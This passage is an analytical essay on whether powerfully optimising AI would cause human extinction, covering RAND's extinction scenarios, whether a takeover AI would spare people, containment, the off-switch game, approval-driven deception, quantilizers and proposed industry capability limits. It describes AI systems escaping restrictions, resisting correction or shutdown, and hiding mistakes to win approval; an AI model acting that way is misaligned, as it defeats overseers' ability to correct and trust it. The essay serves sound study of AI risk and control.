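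| Heating the planet | Carbon dioxide would not be enough. A few hundred million tonnes of much stronger greenhouse gases could leave nowhere habitable. |

RAND estimates that a few thousand survivors could eventually restore the species. To leave fewer than 2,000 of the world's eight billion people alive, a disaster would have to kill all but one person in four million.

RAND concluded that an AI would need four things to cause human extinction: the objective of doing so, control over key physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough, and the ability to keep running without human maintainers. Vermeer adds that none of the scenarios could happen by accident.

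The full report was less reassuring than this may suggest. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, which quotes it at length, RAND said that heating the planet "does present a true extinction threat", though it was unclear how AI would help cause it. RAND also could not rule out extinction by disease. It noted that an attacker could combine methods, and that a small surviving population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

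The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns about such dangers, objected in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025) that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI would keep to these three methods. It also argued that conquerors seldom begin by killing everyone. The Netherlands, for example, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, about one in 8,000 of the population. By this argument, an AI that had taken control could then cause extinction by any means, over any length of time.

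A reader objected that this changed the question, since RAND had set out to study methods of killing everyone. The Dutch example is better evidence about losing control than about extinction. Most of the Dutch survived the occupation, but the occupiers murdered about three quarters of the country's Jews. People's fates after the surrender depended on what the occupiers wanted.

RAND's findings are good evidence that extinction would be hard to bring about while people still run the world, but they provide little evidence about the limit that the third premise describes. RAND's claim that extinction could not happen by accident seems to contradict the idea that people might die as a by-product, but its claim about greenhouse gases assumes that the AI would have to hide its actions from people who could otherwise stop it. A system that nobody could stop would not need to hide, and might release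 the gases as waste from some other project. The amount required is less than the mass of plastic that people make each year.

### The price of sparing people

Many people expect that a system nobody could stop would still leave humans alone because they need so little. The Earth intercepts only about 0.45 billionths of the Sun's light. In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Yudkowsky points out that human bodies run on even less. At 100 watts each, eight billion people use 800 gigawatts, about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, though growing their food takes far more.

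Ryan Greenblatt thinks the biggest drawback of sparing people, for the AIs, would be delay. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), he estimates that keeping people alive would probably slow the AIs' industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Such a delay would reduce the resources they could eventually reach by well under a billionth.

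A rough cosmological calculation supports this figure. A probe that left today at nearly the speed of light could eventually reach places now up to about 17 billion light years away. Because the universe is expanding, that distance shrinks by about one light year per year of delay. Waiting a year therefore puts about 3/(17 × 10⁹) of the reachable volume out of reach, or a little under a fifth of a billionth.

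Because sparing people would take so few resources, even a slight concern for them could lead a system to do it. Suppose a system's score is the share of all reachable resources that it uses for its main goal, plus a bonus w if people survive. If sparing them takes a share c, the system spares them when w > c. With c at a fifth of a billionth, a w of one billionth is enough. Christiano argued that such tiny concerns are common. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and societies spend far more than that on helping animals and on respecting gods that most of their members don't believe in.

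However, a system that cared slightly about people might give them a fixed value rather than a share of its resources. One commenter on Greenblatt's notes imagined a system that loses one point for every person it kills and gains 1,000 points for every star it can use. To this system, eight billion people are worth as much as eight million stars, and the commenter expected it to slow its expansion for their sake. But roughly 10²¹ stars are within reach, and a year's delay would lose it about 1.8 × 10¹¹ of them, some 22,000 times the value it places on people. On these figures, sparing everyone would be worth a delay of less than half an hour.

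Like the agents that strip regions for resources, a system with a fixed amount of concern for people would sacrifice them once the gain was large enough. A system that always set aside a billionth of its resources for people would spare them however powerful it became. The fact that sparing people takes few of a system's resources therefore protects them only if its concern for them grows with those resources or has absolute priority.

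### Slight concern, trade and indifference

Yudkowsky's reply to the argument that sparing people would take few resources applies to systems with no concern for people at all. Bernard Arnault, the French billionaire, had about $170 billion when Yudkowsky wrote, and about $77 is the same fraction of that fortune as the Earth's share is of the Sun's light. Arnault will not send a stranger $77 merely because he would hardly notice it. Similarly, a system that leaves a gap in its solar collectors for the Earth gets slightly less energy, so it will not leave one without a reason. In the formula above, if w is zero, the system does not spare people however small c becomes.

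Yudkowsky accepts that Arnault would spend $77 on something he wanted. He uses the analogy only to refute the claim that people will be safe because the solar system is large, which it does. Greenblatt agrees that an AI with no reason to keep people alive would let them die. They disagree about how likely an AI is to have such a reason.

Trade might give the system a reason to keep humans alive. The economic principle of comparative advantage is that even a country that is better at producing everything gains from trading with one that is worse. But the principle assumes that both countries continue to exist and keep what they own. Suppose the sunlight on a field can feed a worker who makes goods worth 10 to the system, or run machines that make goods worth 1,000. The system gains more by taking the field than by trading with the worker. Yudkowsky gives the example of horses, which cars replaced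 when a horse's work was no longer worth the cost of its hay.

Greenblatt suggests that aliens, or other powerful beings who care about species like ours, could reward an AI for keeping people alive. Soares considers it plausible that an AI would store copies of people's brains and sell them to aliens. But such an AI might well let the people themselves die, and whether that would be human extinction depends on whether the copies count as people.

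A system might also care about people a little. Soares answers that making an AI care about them even slightly, in a way that lasts as it grows more capable, is almost as hard as solving alignment entirely. People who decide to preserve nature might still redesign it, for instance to stop wild animals suffering. A system that preserved humanity might likewise end up with a copy altered to suit its taste. The commenter who imagined the points for stars expected something cruder, such as simulated humans who say "amazing work" all day.

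Some forms of concern are much simpler to get right, though. Another commenter on Soares's essay suggested that AIs shaped by human culture might learn to respect boundaries, so that they would leave existing humans alone but have no wish to create more. Such an AI would not need a theory of what makes a human life go well, just as a person can leave a bird's nest undisturbed without knowing what makes a bird's life go well. It would still have to recognise people correctly, and to understand that leaving them alone includes not destroying what they need to survive, for example by boiling the oceans.

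Human behaviour gives mixed evidence about whether slight concern for a species is enough to save it. People care somewhat about other species and spend money protecting them, but they have also driven many to extinction, often as a by-product of farming or hunting. In most of these cases, sparing the animals would have taken much more than a billionth of people's resources, so human history is a poor test of what happens when sparing a species takes almost none.

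Greenblatt gives three reasons why slight concern might fail even if an AI had it:

- The AI could be so impatient that a month's delay mattered a great deal to it.
- Several AIs could be racing each other. A month costs all of them together very little, but it could cost one competitor most of its share.
- The AI could simply never get round to it, as people and organisations seldom do a good job of pursuing their very smallest priorities.

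Christiano considers the race between AI systems the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover. This reason also depends least on any one system's values, because an AI that wanted to protect people might still lose to one that did not.

Greenblatt thinks there is about an 85 percent chance that a misaligned AI would care at least slightly about people, and about a 70 percent chance that it would care and that this would be enough to spare them. He estimates that a takeover by misaligned AIs would have about a 25 percent chance of causing extinction and would kill about half of all people on average. Industrial expansion accounts for 15 percentage points of the extinction risk, the takeover itself for about 5, and AIs that actively want to kill people, or to change them in ways as bad as death, for about 4. One commenter put the chance of an AI caring even a little at no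 more than 10 to 15 percent. The two estimates differ mostly because they rely on different guesses about the psychology of systems that do not exist yet. Nobody has measured any of these probabilities, and Greenblatt describes his own notes as low-effort and very speculative.

### From conflict to destruction

The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne discuss a shorter argument that AI systems will become extremely powerful and, if they do, will destroy humanity. As Svarc explains in *Defending Alignment*, they examine four "survival stories", each of which would make the argument fail. A scientific barrier might keep AI from becoming so powerful. Humanity might ban the research. Powerful systems might have goals that keep them from destroying humanity. Or people might reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones.

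Cappelen and his co-authors raise problems for all four. Against the hope that AI systems will have safe goals, they argue that companies will build AI workers that pursue long-term goals and serve some people at the expense of others, so the systems will come into serious conflict with humans. They add that seizing control of the Earth would help such systems achieve whatever goals they have.

Svarc replies that conflict need not lead to destruction. Nation-states also plan for the long term, favour some people over others and come into conflict, but this alone is not a strong reason to think they will destroy humanity. Anyone who thinks they will would have to describe a mechanism, such as nuclear weapons in the hands of certain kinds of leader. Cappelen and his co-authors even mention outcomes in which AIs take over the world's government and let humans flourish.

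Like Thorstad, Svarc considers instrumental convergence too weak to show that AI would destroy humanity, because something can be useful without being worth pursuing at the expense of everything else. That would require the stronger claim that, for a wide range of goals, an AI has the best chance of achieving its goals overall by pursuing power even if this destroys humanity. Svarc thinks this claim is much less plausible, because AI systems may have many goals at once, including avoiding violence or deferring to people.

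This is a good objection to any argument that infers extinction directly from conflict. The third premise offers mechanisms, but they work only for goals that give people too little weight, so Svarc's question about what else an AI might want remains open.

Even a system that cared nothing for people might prefer a settlement, because fighting wastes resources. Suppose that it would win a war with probability p, that the winner takes everything, and that the fighting costs the system a share d of what is at stake. It can expect p − d from fighting, so it does better by settling as long as the people's share is less than

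(1 − p) + d.

If p is 90 percent and d is 5 percent, the system would still prefer peace if people kept almost 15 percent of everything. But if the system is almost certain to win, with p at 1 − 10⁻¹² and d at 10⁻¹¹, people could keep only about 10⁻¹¹ of the Sun's light, far less than the 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ that now falls on the Earth.

Any settlement would also require trust, because neither side could easily guarantee that it would keep to the terms. People might later build a rival system, and a system that grew stronger might break its promises. Self-interest therefore favours peace mainly while the two sides are fairly evenly matched. If the system became overwhelmingly stronger, people's survival would depend on whether it, or somebody able to reward it, wanted them to live.

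### Extinction and lesser catastrophes

Cappelen and his co-authors use "destroy humanity" broadly, to include a drastic fall in the human population and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices and control their own destiny. An argument that AI will destroy humanity in this sense could succeed even if nobody died.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* separates extinction from two other permanent outcomes. In an irreversible collapse, people may survive but can never rebuild a civilisation with a worthwhile future. In permanent disempowerment, people lose all meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and have no realistic way to regain it, though they may be healthy and rich. Mass death differs from all three because even the death of billions could leave enough people to recover and govern themselves.

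The four-premise argument best supports the conclusion that people would permanently lose control. If a system pursues a goal that people object to and nobody can restrain it, they have lost control whether or not it kills them. A system that leaves a gap in its solar collectors to let sunlight reach the Earth still decides how large the gap is and how long it stays open. This conclusion does not depend on whether the system is indifferent to people or on how many of them could survive in remote places.

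Mass death follows only with further assumptions, but it could happen in several ways. A weak AI might kill billions during a takeover, AIs racing each other might ruin the climate, or a system might save a small group in a shelter and let everyone else die. Christiano put the chance of billions of deaths after an AI takeover at about 50 percent.

Extinction requires more than the lesser outcomes do, because the disruption has to reach every community, and no system or outside buyer with the power to keep some humans alive can want to do so. The argument meets these conditions fairly well for a goal that gives living people no weight at all, since an unrestrained system would have no reason of its own to spare the last survivors. It is much weaker for goals that include even a slight wish to leave existing people alone, provided that the wish lasts and grows with the system's resources.

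People disagree about whether it matters how likely an AI takeover is to cause extinction. Greenblatt thinks it should hardly change what anyone does, since a takeover would be terrible even if the chance of extinction were 10 percent instead of 90. A commenter on Soares's essay answered that most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies, so telling them without good grounds that they will almost certainly die would mislead them. Soares replied that the essay was meant only to explain why an indifferent AI would kill people, not to show that AI would be indifferent.

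Extinction-level Goodhart's law would be false if many of the goals that designers might realistically specify included enough concern for people to keep some of them alive. Training on human text and rewarding systems for avoiding harm may make such concern more common than among randomly chosen goals. Nobody knows whether such concern would survive unlimited optimisation.

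## Whether restrictions, correction or milder optimisation would prevent it

If people cannot count on a powerful system to care about them, they can try to control it instead. They might confine it, correct its goal when the results look bad, or limit how hard it pursues the goal.

The fourth premise is that restrictions will by default fail to confine a sufficiently powerful system. If nobody can give the system exactly the right goal, safety depends on these restrictions.

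### The chalk circle

The makers of the robot in the chalk circle know that it seeks power, but they want its help with curing cancer and stopping global warming. The robot is useful only if people outside the circle listen to it, so its advice can change what happens there, including how much people trust it. It could also get around the order to stay inside by using another machine, by tampering with the chalk or its own cameras, or in some way nobody foresaw.

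A steel wall would be much better than chalk, but it would still be part of the world the robot acts on. By contrast, a chess program cannot move a bishop along a row, however well it plays, because no move in chess changes the rules. Kovarik and colleagues complain that naive thought experiments about AI treat a system's goal like these rules, as if its definition existed outside the universe. A real system's goal is stored in a computer's memory, and its restrictions depend on walls, software and people.

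A system has a reason to get around a barrier only if the barrier interferes with its goal. If designers could make the rule part of the goal, it would have no such reason, just as someone who hates the idea of stealing doesn't search theft law for loopholes. But they would have to state the rule correctly. A robot whose only goal is to stay inside the circle can send another machine out and still fully achieve that goal. Kovarik and colleagues admit that the first and fourth premises are closely tied here. If anything that matters to people is hard to specify without loopholes, the restrictions meant to protect it are hard to specify too.

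### Whether the premise is true by definition

The premise that a sufficiently powerful system would get round any restriction could be empty, depending on what "sufficiently powerful" means. Let t(R) be the lowest optimisation power at which a system gets round a restriction R. If "sufficiently powerful" just means "more powerful than t(R)", the premise is true by definition. To be informative, it has to mean that t(R) is finite for every restriction people could realistically use, with power measured by something other than success at escaping, such as performance on other tasks.

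This claim could be false, because some protections hold against any amount of intelligence. A one-time pad, for example, encrypts a message with a random key that is as long as the message and used only once. Without the key, even unlimited computing power reveals nothing about the message except its length. But somebody has to store the key, and a system that cannot break the code may still be able to reach the key or its holder. A sealed box that lets nothing in or out might also hold, but nobody could use the system inside. The claim is most plausible for systems people want to use, because using a system means letting its output affect the world.

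Even if t(R) is finite for every restriction R, people might strengthen their restrictions as fast as systems improve. They would be safe for as long as they stayed ahead, though one failure could be enough to end their safety. This is like the endless series of goals in which each goal has a dangerous level of power but no single level is dangerous for all of them.

The phrase "by default" weakens the premise in another way, because it leaves open that a restriction could succeed if people take enough care. A defender can reply that the hypothesis covers only systems that pursue their goals to the extreme, and a successful restriction would prevent that. The reply is fair, but it means that someone who expects good restrictions to work can also accept the hypothesis.

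Failures of today's restrictions are weak evidence about that limit. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped a training sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it from other systems. The case shows that a current system can escape a real enclosure, but also that people noticed and could still stop training and testing.

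### Correcting the goal as the results come in

People could let the system work for a while, look at the results and change its goal, instead of confining it more tightly. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that optimising a fixed proxy goal drives the features it omits to their lowest levels. They also worked out when changing the proxy avoids this.

Without further assumptions about how the system behaves, the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately, because in the worst case it gives up an enormous amount of something the proxy omits for a minute gain in something the proxy includes, before anyone can react. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an "efficient" system, which lowers omitted features only as much as it must to raise the proxy. An efficient recommender on a website could still reduce the diversity of its content, but only to gain revenue or engagement.

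They then define the sensitivity of a feature i as

(∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ),

where U is true utility, C is the cost and sᵢ is the feature's level. This is roughly how much people gain from spending a little more of the budget on that feature. In the website example, where the squares of the four features share a budget, a feature at level s has a sensitivity of 1/(2s). People gain most from more of whatever they have least of.

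If the proxy consists of the most sensitive features, small increases in it also increase true utility. The website starts with revenue and engagement at 2 and diversity and well-being at 6, so revenue plus engagement is a good proxy until all four features reach 5. The designers should then change the proxy or stop optimising.

Designers can correct the system in time only if it changes the world slowly compared with how often they check. Suppose revenue and engagement each rise by 0.1 a day and the designers check once a week. At the first check, the two features are at 5.5 and true utility is at 19.9, just below its maximum of 20. If the features instead rise by 2 a day, the system finishes in less than three days. By the first check, diversity and well-being are at zero and true utility is at 14.1, lower than when the system started.

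Another remedy is to limit the system's impact by holding every omitted feature constant. Any gain in a suitable proxy is then an equal gain in true utility. In the website example, revenue and engagement would stop at 3.74 and true utility would rise from 16 to 19.5. But the designers would have to protect many features that they may not be able to list, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect that doing this reliably will remain hard.

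Combining the two remedies can lead all the way to the best state. In each round, the proxy includes the most sensitive and the least sensitive features, and the system holds the rest constant. With two features at a time, the website gets there in four rounds:

| Features in the proxy | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 16 |
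| Revenue and diversity | 5.48 | 2 | 5.48 | 6 | 18.95 |
| Engagement and well-being | 5.48 | 4.47 | 5.48 | 4.47 | 19.90 |
| Revenue and engagement | 5 | 5 | 5.48 | 4.47 | 19.95 |
| Diversity and well-being | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

No proxy in this table covers more than half of what people value, yet nothing is lost. Neth objects that people use proxies because some features are hard to measure, and the method assumes this difficulty away. Its users must measure every feature, since each may have to enter the proxy at some point. Two of the four rounds above use well-being, which the designers originally left out because it was so hard to measure. Users must also know each feature's sensitivity, which requires measuring true utility, and must hold constant features that they may be unable to observe. The proof that the method reaches the best state also relies on the compactness condition,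 which Neth rejects.

Neth considers a less demanding strategy, "chill optimization". People build the best proxy they can, let the system optimise it, and stop when things start getting worse. Then they try to build a better proxy. This might never reach the best state, and might not even improve on the starting point, but it requires much less information, because people only have to know whether true utility is rising or falling.

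Even that can be hard to know, because the damage may appear long after the system has caused it, or in something nobody measures. Things may also get worse for unrelated reasons, such as a natural disaster, while the system is doing good. Neth suggests that watching several proxies at once helps, although all of them could miss the same feature. Neth finds the strategy plausible for public policy. It also seems reasonable for a website, where a bad month does no lasting harm.

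After extinction, nobody would be left to make the correction. The method works only if the warning comes well before the irreversible harm and the system lets people act on it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out the second condition themselves, saying that the system must not hinder people from changing its proxy.

### A robot that is unsure what people want

A system with a fixed goal has a reason to resist correction, since it will achieve less of that goal if people give it a different one. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed removing this reason by making the system uncertain about its goal. The robot in the paper tries to do what is best for a human but does not know exactly what that is, so it can learn something from the human's decision to switch it off.

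In the game, the robot is considering an action and has three options. It can act at once without consulting the human. It can propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. Or it can switch itself off, which is worth 0.

Suppose the robot estimates an 80 percent chance that the action is worth 10 to the human and a 20 percent chance that it is worth −20.

- Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average.
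- Waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, if the human always decides correctly.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.

The robot therefore waits. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the human is perfectly rational, waiting is never worse than the other options, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out well or badly.

Real people make mistakes, and a robot that is nearly sure of its goal has less to gain from asking them. Suppose the human makes the wrong decision with a fixed probability, whatever is at stake. The robot will wait only if that probability is low enough:

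| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a perfect human | Highest error rate at which it waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also modelled a more realistic human, who seldom errs when much is at stake, and found the same pattern. They do not think a robot should always defer. For example, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the child switch it off. But a system far more capable than any adult might treat all of us as the car treats the toddler. If it also became more certain of people's wishes as it learned, it would have less reason to defer as it became more powerful.

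That would be dangerous only if the system were confident and wrong. The robot in the game starts out aiming to serve the human and assumes that the human's choices reflect what the human wants. Designers have to specify both the aim and the assumption, so the difficulties of the first premise apply here too. For example, if the robot believed that people press the switch at random half the time, waiting would be worth only 2 in the first case above, and the robot would act at once.

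### When approval becomes the target

Kovarik and colleagues raise a broader doubt about correction. One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and training makes the answers they prefer more likely. The researchers argue that if developers keep doing this, the whole process amounts to maximising human approval over the long run. Approval is also a proxy, and a system could pursue it to the extreme.

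Suppose admitting a mistake earns an approval score of 0.3. Hiding it earns 0.9 if nobody finds out and 0 if somebody does. A system that maximises expected approval will admit the mistake only if people discover more than two thirds of the mistakes it hides. Better supervision raises the share they discover, but a more capable system may be better at hiding them. According to Neth, current language models flatter and deceive because users like the results, which is this kind of proxy failure.

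The objection is strongest against a system that plans for future approval, because it has a reason to influence the people who judge it. It is weaker against one that pursues its present goal without considering how people will change that goal. Developers now usually train a model, fix its parameters and release it. Marklund and colleagues note that such a model does not explicitly optimise for outcomes while people use it, although some researchers worry that it may behave as if it did. They still regard continual learning as promising, since the system could ask about outcomes it is unsure of and people could react to what it does. Kovarik and colleagues also see significant promise in these methods, and deny only that they are a "silver bullet".

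### Choosing from the top one percent

Milder optimisation does not require anyone to correct the system in time. In 2015 Jessica Taylor, then at MIRI, proposed the quantilizer, which chooses at random among good options instead of taking the best one. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of a system built to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it accidentally causes a crash.

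The designers begin with a distribution of actions that they trust, such as the trades a careful human might make. The quantilizer ranks these actions by the proxy and picks at random from the top share q, in proportion to their original probabilities. Let γ(a) be the probability of an action a in the trusted distribution and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. An action in the top share becomes 1/q times as likely as before, and the others become impossible, so

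Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q.

Now let c(a) be the harm an action does, which is never below zero. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

expected harm under Q ≤ (1/q) × expected harm under γ.

If q is 1 percent, the expected harm is at most 100 times that of the trusted distribution. If a careful human has a one in a million chance of causing a crash, the quantilizer's chance is at most one in 10,000. This limit holds even if the designers do not know which trades are dangerous, or that crashes are possible.

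If one plan in a million is harmful, a quantilizer that picks at random from the top-scoring 1 percent of plans will choose a harmful one at most once in 10,000 times, however many plans it considers. A maximiser has no such bound, and will almost certainly find a high-scoring harmful plan if it searches long enough.

The bound is also stricter than a penalty on KL divergence. In the earlier example of heavy-tailed errors, such a penalty would let a model raise the probability of an enormous error from 10⁻¹⁸ to 10⁻⁵. A quantilizer at 1 percent could raise it to at most 10⁻¹⁶.

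The guarantee depends on the trusted distribution. Multiplying a small risk by a hundred may be acceptable when the worst result is a bad trade, but not when it is extinction. Quantilizing one step at a time also weakens the guarantee. If a system picks from the top 1 percent at each of ten steps, a particular sequence of ten actions can become 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, times as likely. The designers could have it choose among whole plans instead, but they would then need a trusted distribution of whole plans.

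The distribution may even include plans that lead to the extreme optimisation the method is meant to avoid. Suppose that one time in a thousand, the trusted people would solve a task by building and running a powerful maximiser. If such plans score well, the quantilizer could choose one up to a tenth of the time.

The bound limits good actions as much as harmful ones. If a human researcher would propose a cure for cancer once in a billion attempts, a quantilizer at 1 percent would propose it at most once in ten million. To make that proposal likely, the designers would have to lower q to about one in a billion, and the guarantee would then allow a billion times the original harm. A quantilizer is therefore most useful for tasks that people already sometimes do well.

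### Goldilocks' law

Marklund and colleagues proved that some intermediate amount of optimisation can be better than either none or too much, a result they call Goldilocks' law. It complements their bound on how much information a safe goal needs, which applies to a system capable enough to fully optimise its goal.

Their starting point is a policy that carries no information about the world or about what people want. An untrained humanoid robot is an example. It falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. Let P₀ spread its probability evenly over the best policies of this kind. The system then chooses a new distribution P over policies to maximise

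λ × (expected proxy score) − D(P‖P₀),

where D is the KL divergence and λ is the optimisation pressure. At λ = 0 the system stays at its harmless starting point, and as λ grows it moves further away in search of a higher score.

According to Goldilocks' law, for any limit above zero on the information a proxy carries, some proxy within that limit does better than the starting point at some pressure λ above zero. The only other condition is that some starting policies may turn out better than others.

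Suppose that of 1,000 policies, 500 are mediocre, with a true value of 0.4, and 499 are good, with a true value of 0.8. The proxy scores these 999 correctly. The last policy is disastrous, with a true value of 0, but the proxy scores it at 1.

| Optimisation pressure λ | Chance of the disastrous policy | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.60 |
| 10 | 1.4% | 0.78 |
| 20 | 9.9% | 0.72 |
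| 30 | 45% | 0.44 |
| 50 | 98% | 0.02 |

At a pressure of 10, the system avoids most of the mediocre policies and seldom picks the disastrous one. This pressure gives the best average result, but the average is a poor guide to safety if the disaster is extinction, because the chance of disaster has already risen fourteenfold. The theorem is about averages and does not show how to find the right pressure for a real system or how large the gain will be.

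Developers already limit optimisation by keeping a model close to its earlier behaviour during reinforcement learning or by stopping training early, as Marklund and colleagues describe. Both methods reduce how much the system can achieve. If the example included one brilliant policy that the proxy also scored at 1, the system would choose it as often as the disastrous one, about 1.4 percent of the time at a pressure of 10. People hope very capable systems will do things nobody knows how to do, but a limit that keeps a system near familiar behaviour makes those things rare too. This gives developers and their competitors a reason to raise the pressure.

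### Agreed limits on capability

A developer that holds back alone may lose customers to one that does not. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman therefore proposed that AI companies agree on common limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. A company would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold.

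This would restrict the companies instead of the system, which avoids part of the fourth premise because a system that is never built doesn't need to be confined. The proposal also covers a danger that the four-premise argument leaves out, which is that a system with a perfect goal might still be beyond human control. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the proposal's warning that even if AI is perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control".

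However, Constantin notes that the proposal leaves open where the first limit should be, who would check that companies comply, and what would happen to a company that did not. In a commentary with the same title as the proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. This criticism is too harsh on the idea, but it is fair until the first threshold has a number.

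OpenAI's preferred measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of its training. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using it to compare companies' models and inform shared safety standards. A model with a perplexity of 2 is as uncertain about the next fragment of text as if it were choosing between two equally likely ones. A model's loss is the logarithm of its perplexity, so lower is better for both.

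The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and that OpenAI's models began resolving open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76. A small change in loss can therefore accompany a very large change in what a model can do, so it would matter a great deal exactly where a limit was set.

Kaplan (2026), a co-founder of the rival company Anthropic, replied on its behalf in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw serious drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, among other things. The Rupture Brief gives his example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, which have nearly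 the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index.

Kaplan's objection describes a case of Goodhart's law. If companies agreed to limit only pretraining loss, they could keep making models more capable through reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss doesn't measure. Kaplan warns that this may be the more dangerous path. The four-premise argument gives a reason to agree, because reinforcement learning optimises a model for a reward that is usually a proxy for the intended goal. The limit could therefore encourage the kind of optimisation that the argument is about.

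Companies also measure loss on their own private code, so a score of 0.8 at one may not mean the same as 0.8 at another. Kaplan suggests placing outside evaluators inside the companies. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, is more favourable to the measure and considers it a good candidate for one among several. He also quotes a commentator who doubts that it is exactly right for setting the pace but thinks it is much better than computing power alone, because developers keep getting more from the same amount of computing.

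## What the whole argument assumes, and whether it can be tested

Quantilizers and agreed limits on capability are meant to keep a system from pursuing its goal to the extreme. They might prevent a disaster, but they cannot refute a hypothesis about what would happen if a system did pursue its goal that far. A critic of the argument has to show that a premise is false or that the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises.

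### From one premise to the next

The first premise is that any goal people can realistically specify will be imperfect, and the second is that a mis-specified goal gives a system reasons to disrupt its environment. The argument needs "imperfect" and "mis-specified" to mean the same thing. If both mean that the goal ranks some outcomes differently from true utility, the first premise is nearly certain, but the second is too strong. For example, a system whose goal matched human values exactly, except that it slightly overrated oaks compared with beeches, would plant too many oaks but wouldn't kill anyone. If "mis-specified" instead means that the goal's highest-ranked outcomes are terrible, the second premise is much more plausible, but the first no longer guarantees that realistic goals are mis-specified in this sense.

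In the limit, only the top of a goal's ranking affects the outcome, so the size of the error alone doesn't determine the result. At the junction with 20 switches, a goal could rank the best setting first, put the more than a million others in the wrong order, and still lead to the best one, while a goal that is wrong only about the crash could lead to the crash. The argument therefore works only if realistic goals are wrong at the top of the ranking.

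The argument has a smaller gap before the third premise, which is about unlimited disruption. A system that has to build one telescope has a reason to level one hilltop but not a second. The third premise applies only if further disruption keeps serving the goal, however much has already happened.

The fourth premise fits the rest of the argument better. The second premise is about goals "in the absence of additional constraints", and the fourth explains why constraints imposed from outside would fail. But that explanation does not apply if leaving people alone is part of the goal itself, because a system has no reason to get round its own goal.

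With the gaps filled, the argument has three steps: nearly every realistic goal goes wrong when optimised to the extreme, nearly all of those goals keep rewarding disruption, and nearly all of those would lead to everyone's death if nothing outside the goal prevented it. The exceptions at each step add up. If each step holds for 95 percent of the goals that reach it, 86 percent of realistic goals end in extinction, which is arguably still "virtually any". If each step holds for 80 percent, the figure falls to 51 percent.

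### Goals that seem to escape

Some simple goals do not favour extinction in the limit, because people are still alive in some of their top-ranked outcomes.

The simplest safe goal is to do nothing, but it is safe only if it concerns what the system does now and not the state of things afterwards. A system whose goal is to stay off for as long as possible could do better by first making sure that nobody could ever switch it on again.

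Another candidate is a goal that the system can fully meet. In Bostrom's example, a system told to make exactly 32 paperclips keeps recounting them because each recount makes it slightly more certain of the number. Its designers could instead have it treat all plans that reach 99 percent certainty as equally good. This goal favours neither extinction nor survival. Everyone is alive in many of its top-ranked outcomes, but a plan that makes the paperclips and then poisons the oceans scores just as well. The danger then depends on how the system chooses among these plans, which the goal doesn't specify. If it picks at random from a thousand such plans, ten of which would kill everyone, the chance of extinction is one in a hundred.

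The argument is harder to apply to goals about the system's own actions. Marklund and colleagues contrast consequentialist objectives with deontological ones, which concern actions directly, as when developers train a system to imitate people. Kovarik and colleagues include such goals in their hypothesis. A system might have the goal of always doing what a careful librarian would most probably do next, judging by what the system already knows. More computing power might improve its guesses, but the goal gives it no reason to acquire any unless the librarian would. The reason for the second premise, that almost anything can serve as a resource, therefore does not apply to this system.

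A defender could reply that such goals are of limited use. Marklund and colleagues think the great promise of superintelligence is that it could do things people do not know how to do, and that this relies on consequentialist objectives. A designer can use such an objective to reward a system for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it, whereas a system that imitates librarians will not find a cure. But much of the work people want from AI is work they already know how to do, so goals such as imitation are a much less trivial exception than a machine that switches itself off.

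"Virtually any" therefore has to exclude a good deal:

- goals that ask for nothing beyond the present act
- goals that the system can fully meet
- goals that judge acts instead of results
- goals that protect living people well enough, including a fully correct specification of human values.

The remaining goals assign scores to outcomes, can always be achieved more fully with more resources, and give too little weight to people's survival. The hypothesis is close to true by definition for these goals. It is informative only if most of the goals developers would give a powerful system are of this kind.

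How common dangerous goals are among those that developers would choose depends on what developers want and what training produces. Counting all possible goals does not help to show how common they are, because no developer would choose a goal at random.

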